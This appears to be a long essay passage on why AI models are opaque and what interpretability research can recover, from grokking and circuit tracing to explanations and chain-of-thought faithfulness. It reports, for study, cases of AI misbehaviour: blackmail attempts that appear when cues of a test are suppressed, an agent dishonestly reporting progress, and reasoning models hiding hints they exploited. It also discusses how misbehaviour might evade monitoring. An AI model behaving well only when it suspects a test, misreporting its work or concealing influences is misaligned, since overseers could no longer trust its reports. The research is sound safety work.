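Computers could do the searching instead of people, and some researchers have asked how long that would take. They use computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem counts as tractable if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

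*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies this to questions about a model's verdict. The models take a list of yes-or-no features and output yes or no. One question is whether changing at most k features would reverse the verdict. Another is whether k features are a sufficient reason, meaning that they fix the verdict whatever values the other features have. A third is how many of the inputs that fit a partial description would get a yes.

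A spam filter shows why the type of model matters. Suppose it adds 5 points for many links, 3 for the word "free" and 1 for a lack of replies, and blocks accounts with 7 points or more. An account with all three features has 9 points. Removing the links lowers its score to 4, so that one change is enough to unblock it. The links and the word "free" add up to 8 points on their own, so those two features are a sufficient reason for the block. Each feature in a filter like this always counts for the same amount, so the program can rank the changes by size and make the largest first.

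In a neural network, one feature can reverse the effect of another. Two changes may do nothing separately and flip the verdict together, so ranking them one at a time can fail. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to try and about 75 million sets of five. Barceló and colleagues prove the following:

| Question about the verdict | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
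| Can k changes reverse it? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | tractable | believed harder than NP-complete |
| How many matching inputs get a yes? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

#P-complete problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones, and researchers believe they are even harder. The diagrams generalise decision trees, the linear models are like the spam filter, and the networks are multilayer perceptrons, a basic type in which each layer of units feeds the next.

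In the table, neural networks never do better than the other two kinds of model, which fits their reputation for being hard to interpret. But this kind of hardness should not be equated with incomprehensibility. A person can follow a tree-like diagram from the top to the verdict by answering one question at a time, yet finding the shortest sufficient reason for that verdict is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability.

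*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that the questions can become harder when we ignore inputs that would never occur, such as an account with a thousand posts and no words. If a neural network identifies the realistic inputs, its complexity mainly determines how hard the questions are, even when the model that people want explained is as simple as the spam filter.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the inside of multilayer perceptrons rather than the input. One of their problems is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that on its own gives the same output as the whole network for one given input. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many such problems, they also rule out efficient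 methods that reliably come close to the best solution.

Adolfi and colleagues also found some easier problems. For example, computers can efficiently find a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit it can't do without. One way is to start with the whole network, delete units one after another until the output changes, and then put the last one back. The remaining circuit probably contains many superfluous units, but the researchers show that it is still useful for predicting and changing what the network does.

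All the hardness results concern the worst case. If the field's usual assumptions are right, no method is fast on every possible network, but trained networks are a small and unusual subset of those and could be much easier. Training offers a precedent. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts that Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers nevertheless train vastly larger networks every day, partly because they use more units than necessary and accept some errors.

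Researchers who look for circuits do something similar. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. A method can be this fast without contradicting the proofs, as long as it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit every time.

Adolfi and colleagues defend analysing the worst case because, they argue, researchers know too little about these problems to assume anything more favourable. They add that existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the model, and take this as a sign that the problems are hard in practice too. This is some evidence, but the methods might also fail because they are crude or because they assume that each part performs only one operation. Even if circuits were proved easy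 to find, people might still be unable to understand them, since the smallest circuit for a task might have a million units.

### Whether this opacity is new

Humphreys wrote his article in reply to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He answered that before the 1940s theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to people.

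An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) objects that people recognised opacity in Humphreys's sense long before computers, in nature, in society and in themselves. They long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see, but not the process in between. People also cannot observe everything their own brains do. This is compatible with Humphreys's claims about theoretical science, but it undermines the impression that people have never had to deal with this kind of opacity before.

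Science also depends on processes that people cannot follow. Paßmann and Boersma, in *Unknowing Algorithms*, take an example from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. Heart surgeons want to be present when a colleague removes the donor heart, so that they can see and feel the organ they will transplant. Nobody can state what information they gain, but everyone agrees that they need to be there. Brain research may face the same formal obstacle as research into models. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding a cognitive system through its circuits would be computationally hard even without practical difficulties, and that approximation would not help.

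Software was hard to understand even before machine learning, as Weizenbaum complained. Climate models are a current example of opaque programs written entirely by people. Creel describes how programmers join many smaller models, of clouds, oceans and ice, and add kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory, to make the combined program run. As a result, people may not know which algorithm the program carries out.

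Esposito concedes much of this in her 2021 reply to commentators. She writes that opacity from secrecy or lack of expertise "has always been the case with technologies", and that some established statistical methods looked opaque for a long time. She sees a new difficulty in machines that learn by themselves, from clues that their programmers mostly don't know. No amount of expertise would therefore make their procedures understandable.

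Learning algorithms differ from other software and from bureaucracies, where somebody usually had a reason for each step. A large tax office may produce a decision that none of its staff can fully explain, but an investigator can ask each official who handled the file for their reasons and put them together. Humphreys similarly notes that when a team of researchers divides up a proof, no single person may understand all of it, but somebody understands each part.

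However, children also learn from clues that their teachers don't know, so learning does not distinguish algorithms from brains. The difference is that researchers can read every number in a model, stop it halfway, copy it and run it again with one number changed, and they can do none of this with a living brain. It is new for people to build something and have a complete record of what it does, yet be unable to say how it works.

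### Whether it will last

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of AI systems, while others treat it as a feature of what people are in a position to know. On the second view, people can overcome opacity by acquiring better instruments and concepts, without any change to the system. Esposito claims that no amount of expertise would help, which implies that the opacity is permanent. But she bases this claim on non-triviality, which does not explain why models with fixed parameters are opaque.

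Humphreys is less pessimistic than his definition suggests. His example is a pendulum whose equations only a computer can solve, step by step, and he agrees that mathematicians might one day find a direct solution. He writes that the opacity "would disappear" if they did, even though human nature would be unchanged. People still could not follow the old calculation, but they would no longer need to. In 2004 he nevertheless argued that scientists must stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed. Creel calls this premature, because the right kind of partial transparency may be enough for the purpose at hand.

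The arithmetic would still take a person 6,000 years, so in that sense the limit is permanent. A shorter description of what a model does might exist, as one does for the sum of the invoices, but this is not guaranteed. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits, whereas a book of a million characters takes up about 8 million. There are far more possible models of that size than possible books of that length, so almost none of the models could have a book that describes it exactly.

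This counting argument is weakened by the fact that training doesn't pick models at random, many different sets of parameters behave alike, and a useful description can leave things out. Stored facts also account for some of a language model's size. A telephone directory is too long to memorise, but it is easy to explain how to look up a number in it. If a model's facts were stored separately from the method for using them, a short account of the method might be enough for many purposes. But training doesn't require this separation, and superposition suggests that the same units may be used both to store facts and to carry out the method.

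## What interpretability research has been able to reconstruct

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to determine which computations a model performs by studying its parameters and internal activity. For at least one trained network, they have found a short description that explains nearly everything it does. The network was tiny and only did addition, but it learned to add without being given a method, and the method it learned is not the one people use.

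### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to add numbers from 0 to 112. The sums wrapped around as they do on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Counting returned to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 made 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

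Other researchers had reported in 2022 that networks learn such tasks in an odd order, which they called grokking, and this network did the same. It quickly got every training sum right but failed on the others, as if it had memorised a list of answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get the others right too, and soon it was almost perfect. By then it must have had a general method, and Neel Nanda set out to find it in the parameters.

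It turned out that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

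cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 270 and 150 degrees these give 0.5 and about 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, gets the maximum score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, which is almost as high. A second circle, on which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, separates them more clearly because the neighbours get −0.87 there. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2, its neighbours get 0 and no other number gets more than 1. The network with 113 hours used five circles, on which one hour is a turn of about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees.

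Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. If the account is right, only ten patterns of activity matter for the answer, a sine and a cosine for each circle. When the researchers deleted everything except these ten, the network's error fell by half. When they deleted only the ten, the network did worse than random guessing. Of the 512 units in the main layer, 433 responded mostly to a single circle, and replacing their activity with values from the formulas left the accuracy unchanged. The other 79 units fit the account less well, so even here the reconstruction is incomplete.

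Once the researchers knew the method, they could look back and see when it had developed. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 rounds. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built up the circles, but its answers to the test sums remained poor, so anyone judging it by those answers would have missed this progress. Those answers improved only when the network shed the memorised ones. A part of the training that shrinks unneeded parameters encouraged it to do so. Such advance notice of a new ability would be useful in a larger model, but Nanda and colleagues got it in retrospect, by tracking the five circles they had found in the finished network. They concede that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

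*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures and has to draw the result. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that researchers got different circuits for the same task when they changed the training settings. Two networks that give the same answer to every sum may therefore need to be investigated separately.

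The adding network was also an easy case. It had one task, people knew all the right answers, and the researchers could try every possible input. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues expected larger models to require automated methods.

### Features, graphs and interventions

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, published a partly automated method for interpreting language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

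Researchers begin by splitting the model's activity into features. A model can spread three features over two units, so labelling the units is not much use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the layers of units in the first, with a penalty for each feature it activates. This pushes the second network to use a few specialised features at a time instead of many vague ones. Their largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers read passages in which it is active. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

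Researchers next trace how the features influence one another on a particular prompt. One feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a Texas feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 3. Together, these contributions form an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program removes about 90% of the features, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

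The graph describes the imitation, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the real model. To test them, researchers change the activity of a feature in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, "Dallas" activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although the model also used a shortcut that bypassed this reasoning. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find California features. When they activated those features in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

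This account identifies an intermediate step, and someone who knows the step can predict what the model will do if the step changes. There was no such account for the chatbot that named Sydney as Australia's capital.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku combined the results of several groups of features, whereas the small network used a single procedure. One group used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others estimated the size of the sum with varying precision, for example as roughly 92. Together these gave Haiku's answer of 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

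When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. Its estimate of the size remained, but the last digit was now that of 9 plus 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. So the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it didn't reliably predict what the answer would become. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such "numerology".

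The addition example also shows how easily people can mislabel a feature. Judging from text samples alone, the researchers had thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake by charting the feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make such a chart for a feature that seems to represent, say, reluctance to answer.

### What the graphs leave out

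Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They decided what counted as satisfying, and the examples they published come from that quarter. They write that even in these examples, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the imitation covers only part of the model. A transformer also has a mechanism called attention, which moves information from one token to another, and the method copies the attention of the original run. The graph therefore shows which information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, Haiku chose B because a feature had marked it as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct,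 which is what a person checking the answer would want to know.

The imitation is also imprecise. The largest version for Haiku has a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. This error appears in the graphs as "error nodes", which influence other features but have no causes of their own. In one test, the researchers asked for a program to steal passwords and scrambled the capital letters in the request. Haiku refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The imitation is likely to handle such unusual inputs worst, though they will often be the ones that most interest people who oversee a model.

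Sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents facts about an unfamiliar person, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The graphs normally show only active features, so the investigator would have to search through tens of millions of inactive ones.

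Finally, the imitation may reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Intervening in the real model guards against this problem, but the researchers usually chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their intervention method guarantees some of the agreement among features. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento, which the method does not guarantee.

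### Reading the words a model is ready to use

A newer method from Anthropic avoids the imitation and searches only for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the method and applies it to several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Like training, the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues uses a slope. Its slope measures how the probability of each word, now or later in the text, changes when the activity in a layer changes slightly. The slope from a single text would partly reflect that text's peculiarities, so they average it over a thousand texts. This gives them one pattern of activity for each word in the vocabulary. They can then stop the model at any point and list the words whose patterns are strongest.

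For example, researchers had Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was high on the list in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that required such an unspoken step. The swap produced the predicted answer for 70 per cent of the questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

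These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect. In another set of 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues measured the model's full activity for an unspoken concept and divided it into the part that the word patterns could express and the much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from spreading to the word patterns.

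Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Information about the language must also exist in a form that the lens doesn't detect, or at least that the swap doesn't alter.

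The lens has nevertheless revealed things that the output did not show. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he is about to shut it down. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "leverage" while the model was reading about the affair, and also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed about 30 words related to artificial situations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour in the original test had depended partly on signs that the situation was not real. It still refused in the other 167 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

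In the same paper, the lens helped to explain why a new kind of training worked. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it on reflections that appealed to ethical principles. Afterwards it behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress, the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. In a second test, where the model was given role-playing instructions to deceive users, the training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but suppressing such words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have come from changes that these words do not cover.

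The lens has other limits. It works with single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in a text that a model will read) appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how words relate to each other, so "threat" and "executive" might appear together whether the executive is the source of the threat or its target. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly meaningless, and some later lists make no sense to the researchers either. The researchers also warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using these patterns, just as it continued the Spanish passage without them.

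Outsiders have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with the "global workspace", a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain, is more contentious. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss it from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and swapping "spider" for "ant" works the same way whether or not it does.

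### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Most of this research looks for concepts that people already have, such as Texas or spiders, but a model that plays a game better than any person may also have concepts of its own. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. According to a study that Nanda and colleagues cite, it acquired many human chess concepts early in training and later rediscovered human opening theory.

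In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players. They chose chess positions that illustrated these concepts and presented them to four top grandmasters, all of whom became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn.

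The experiment counts against Esposito's boldest claim, that no human mind could understand what such systems do, at least for concepts that the method can extract. But it had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, so it can't show how well anyone else would learn the concepts. Solving selected positions also doesn't prove that the grandmasters would win more games.

Go players had already learned from AlphaGo's move 37 by studying the move itself. Schut and colleagues instead started from the inside of AlphaZero's network, which allowed them to choose examples of a single idea. A player who has understood the idea, unlike one who merely copies the program, can judge whether the program's next move of that kind makes sense. The player still doesn't know how the network calculated the move, but knowing why the move is good may be more useful for judging it.

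### Whether to aim for the whole

Nanda's work on the adding network is among the most complete reconstructions of a trained network, but he no longer expects anything similar for large models. By 2025 he was leading the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes an interview from that July in which he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He thought models were too messy for researchers ever to give the robust guarantees some people want.

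His team announced a change of direction at the end of that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models and instead pick safety problems in current models, measure progress on test tasks, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) gave an example in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity had been more effective than more elaborate methods. One example is weak evidence for abandoning a research goal, but it fits with the graphs that gave insight into only a quarter of the prompts after years of work on the underlying tools.

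Researchers at Anthropic are more hopeful about a similar record. Lindsey and colleagues still say they aim to reverse-engineer how models work, and they compare their tools to early microscopes, which were also limited in what they could show. They can point to rapid progress. In 2023 the best example was a network that added numbers, and two years later researchers were changing intermediate steps in a commercial chatbot. Ameisen and colleagues also found that larger imitations reproduce the original more accurately and have more interpretable features. But when the researchers disturbed both the imitations and the original, the larger imitations showed signs of being slightly less faithful to the original's mechanisms. Imitating the output better may therefore not be enough to reveal the whole mechanism.

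Others think the pragmatists will give up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers have to compete on test scores with methods that never look inside a model, only work that raises the scores will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a fair point about basic research, but it doesn't show that complete reconstruction is the right bet, because people forget the ambitious programmes that failed. It also doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision about a model already in use.

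How much reconstruction is enough depends on its purpose. In his introduction to the July interview, Robert Wiblin writes that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through, if they combine it with other techniques. Taken literally, this means catching a given concept at a given moment 81 per cent of the time. If a model passes through ten incriminating steps on the way to a harmful action, and each has the same independent chance of being caught, investigators would recover all ten only about 12 per cent of the time. The tool would therefore be poor for reconstructing the whole plan, but it would be excellent for raising an alarm, because investigators would almost never miss all ten steps.

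However, the steps are probably not independent. If the lens has no single word for a concept, it can miss that concept at every step, and if the model has practised a form of misbehaviour until it can do it without the word patterns, all ten steps may go undetected. An overseer who sees "fake" on the list while a model is writing a report has good reason to stop the model and check the report. If the word isn't there, the overseer still has to check the report in some other way.

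## Asking the machine for an explanation

An overseer can also ask a model how it reached its result. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the description from text about arithmetic. The description is wrong about the model's own computation, which combined a rough estimate with a separate last digit. It still helps someone check the sum, because they can follow each step and confirm that the answer is 95.

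A researcher who studies how Haiku adds would reject this explanation, but it may be enough for other people. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) argues that a machine can explain its results without becoming transparent, and that people can exercise control through such explanations. She bases the argument on Luhmann's theory, in which two sides can communicate without sharing any thoughts.

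### Luhmann's theory of communication

Most theories treat communication as a transfer. The sender puts a thought into words, and communication succeeds if the receiver ends up with the same thought, or at least part of it. Luhmann started from the receiver instead. As Esposito presents his theory, communication happens when somebody realises that somebody else has said something, and it combines three selections: information, utterance and understanding.

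Suppose a man leaves a note for his flatmate saying that the milk is off. The information is that the milk is sour when it could have been fine. The utterance is his decision to tell her, and to do it with a note. Understanding happens when she reads the note as a message from him. Even if she takes his warning as a reproach, they have communicated. If the note falls behind the fridge and she never reads it, they haven't, even though he meant to tell her. If she smells the milk herself, she gets the same information without communication, because nobody told her.

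The definition even covers messages that nobody sent. In one of Esposito's examples, a man waves away a fly and an onlooker thinks he is saying goodbye. In another, a reader mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an interpretation of it. Both count as communication because the receiver understood something as an utterance and others can respond to it.

On the transfer view, nobody can communicate with an algorithm, because it has no thoughts to share. Luhmann's view leaves open whether people can. In her 2025 article on chatbots, Esposito compares chatbot users to the article's readers, who don't have access to her thoughts either and use her words to form their own.

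Luhmann set a further condition, which he called double contingency. Each side could act differently, each decides based on what the other might do, and both know this. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor are in this situation when each waits to see which way the other will step. A watch and its owner are not. Esposito's critics disagree with her about whether a chatbot and its user are.

### Explanation without transparency

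People usually ask for an explanation when communication becomes difficult. When a woman asks her flatmate why he left a note instead of throwing the milk away, he says he was late for work. He says nothing about his neurons, which he couldn't describe anyway. Luhmann described explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that they give the other person more to respond to. Whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking. A surgeon may tell a patient's family a simple story about what went wrong and give her colleagues a technical account.

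Giustiniano (2022) points out in *Dalla cognizione alla comunicazione* ("From cognition to communication") that black boxes in this sense are not unusual. People can't look into each other's minds or see fully into their own. Everyone knows this, and people coordinate by communicating.

Esposito applies this to machines by distinguishing transparency from explainability, which the technical literature often conflates. Transparency is passive, since a small model is transparent if a skilled person could follow its workings, even if nobody tries. Explainability is active because the system has to produce something in response to a request. The procedure that produces the explanation can be separate from the one that produced the result, just as people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. A rejected applicant, an auditor and an engineer can each get a different explanation of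 the same decision.

Control then is a form of steering, in which users understand enough to respond to the result, object to it and contest it. Many researchers assume that the best-performing models are the least transparent, and the writer David Weinberger warned that demanding explanations could amount to making AI "artificially stupid". Explaining the result afterwards could avoid this problem, because the model can remain as complicated as it needs to be.

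Esposito limits the claim in two ways. A successful explanation shows only that users can make sense of it, and they may still use the result badly. She also says that the information in the explanation usually differs from the information the machine used. The second point is a larger concession than she makes it sound, because someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on.

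### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants a score, and the bank lends to those who score 60 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €12,000 scores 52. The bank can't follow the model's calculation, but it can run the model as often as it likes. To explain the refusal, a second program invents four similar applicants and has the model score them too:

| Income (€) | Debts (€) | Score |
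|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (the real applicant) | 12,000 | 52 |
| 32,000 | 12,000 | 56 |
| 28,000 | 12,000 | 48 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 55 |
| 30,000 | 14,000 | 49 |

The program then fits the simplest formula that matches these scores. Between incomes of €28,000 and €32,000 the score rises by 8 points, or 2 points per €1,000. An extra €4,000 of debt lowers it by 6 points, or 1.5 points per €1,000. With both amounts in thousands, the formula is

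score = 52 + 2 × (income − 30) − 1.5 × (debts − 12)

LIME, a widely used method, works in much the same way, but it uses many more invented cases and gives more weight to those that most resemble the real case. Its formulas rarely fit as neatly as this one.

The applicant needs 8 more points. According to the formula, she could get them by earning €4,000 more or owing about €5,300 less. This is a good explanation by Esposito's standard because the applicant can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly, argue that it should count her bonus, or pay off some debt and apply again.

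But suppose the model also ignores any income above €33,000 and deducts 10 points from everyone who lives in her part of town, and the formula shows neither rule. If she finds a job that pays €34,000, the formula predicts a score of 60, but the model gives her 58 and the bank refuses her again. If she had lived elsewhere, she would have scored 62 the first time. All four invented applicants had her address, so the deduction lowered every score in the table equally and didn't affect the differences between them. Everything the bank told her about small changes in income and debt was correct, but it led her to look for a better-paid job when she should have been complaining about the deduction.

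The bank could have found the deduction by inventing an applicant with a different address, but somebody would have had to think of trying that. The designer of the explanation program also has to choose how much the invented cases should differ from the real one. If the incomes are €24,000 and €36,000 instead of €28,000 and €32,000, the model gives 40 and 58, and income seems to be worth only 1.5 points per €1,000, the same as debt. The figure from the narrower range is right for small changes, while the figure from the wider one averages over a range in which income partly stops counting. An applicant who receives only one figure can't tell that the designer had a choice.

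Unlike Haiku's account of carrying the 1, such a formula predicts what the model will do in other cases, so anyone with access to the model can test it.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, produce a chain of thought that looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers want to know how faithful it is, meaning how well it matches the process that produced the answer. They can rarely observe that process in full, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

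Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether two reasoning models disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and, when a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends this study.

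Young repeated the test with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with a different kind of hint, always pointing to the same wrong answer. One kind only changed the order of the options. It rarely worked, and Young left it out of the comparison. The other five led to 10,276 changed answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, according to a Claude model that acted as judge:

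| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that suggested cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young cites another study, which tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Someone who reads chains of thought to find out why a model is right may therefore learn less than someone looking for misconduct.

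Models differed just as much, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only about 7 per cent of this variation. The kind of training appears to matter, since reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

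These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice as much as in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge probably counted more statements as acknowledgments, and the model may have been updated in the meantime. The choice of judge had a large effect even within his study. The Claude judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, and sent only the others to a panel of models. For the professor's opinion, the result was 53.9 per cent with the Claude judge and 97.3 per cent with the second procedure. A model can evidently mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of its own analysis, and readers would disagree about whether this discloses the hint's influence or conceals it. Young also ran each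 question without a hint only once, so some models may have changed their answers by coincidence. The study would then count them as unfaithful for not reporting an influence that didn't exist.

Users often see only the final answer. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and give few reasons of any kind. In either case, the final answer leaves out most of what the user would need to object to it.

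She can conclude little from an explanation that mentions no hint unless she knows how often the model omits hints that influenced its answers. Suppose hints influence 30 of every 100 answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If it mentions 70 per cent of the hints that did, 79 answers come without a mention, and hints influenced 9 of those, or about 11 per cent. If it mentions 25 per cent, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the proportion is about 24 per cent, hardly better than the 30 per cent she would have assumed without reading anything. When the model does mention a hint, she has something definite to challenge.

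### Reading a text addressed to nobody

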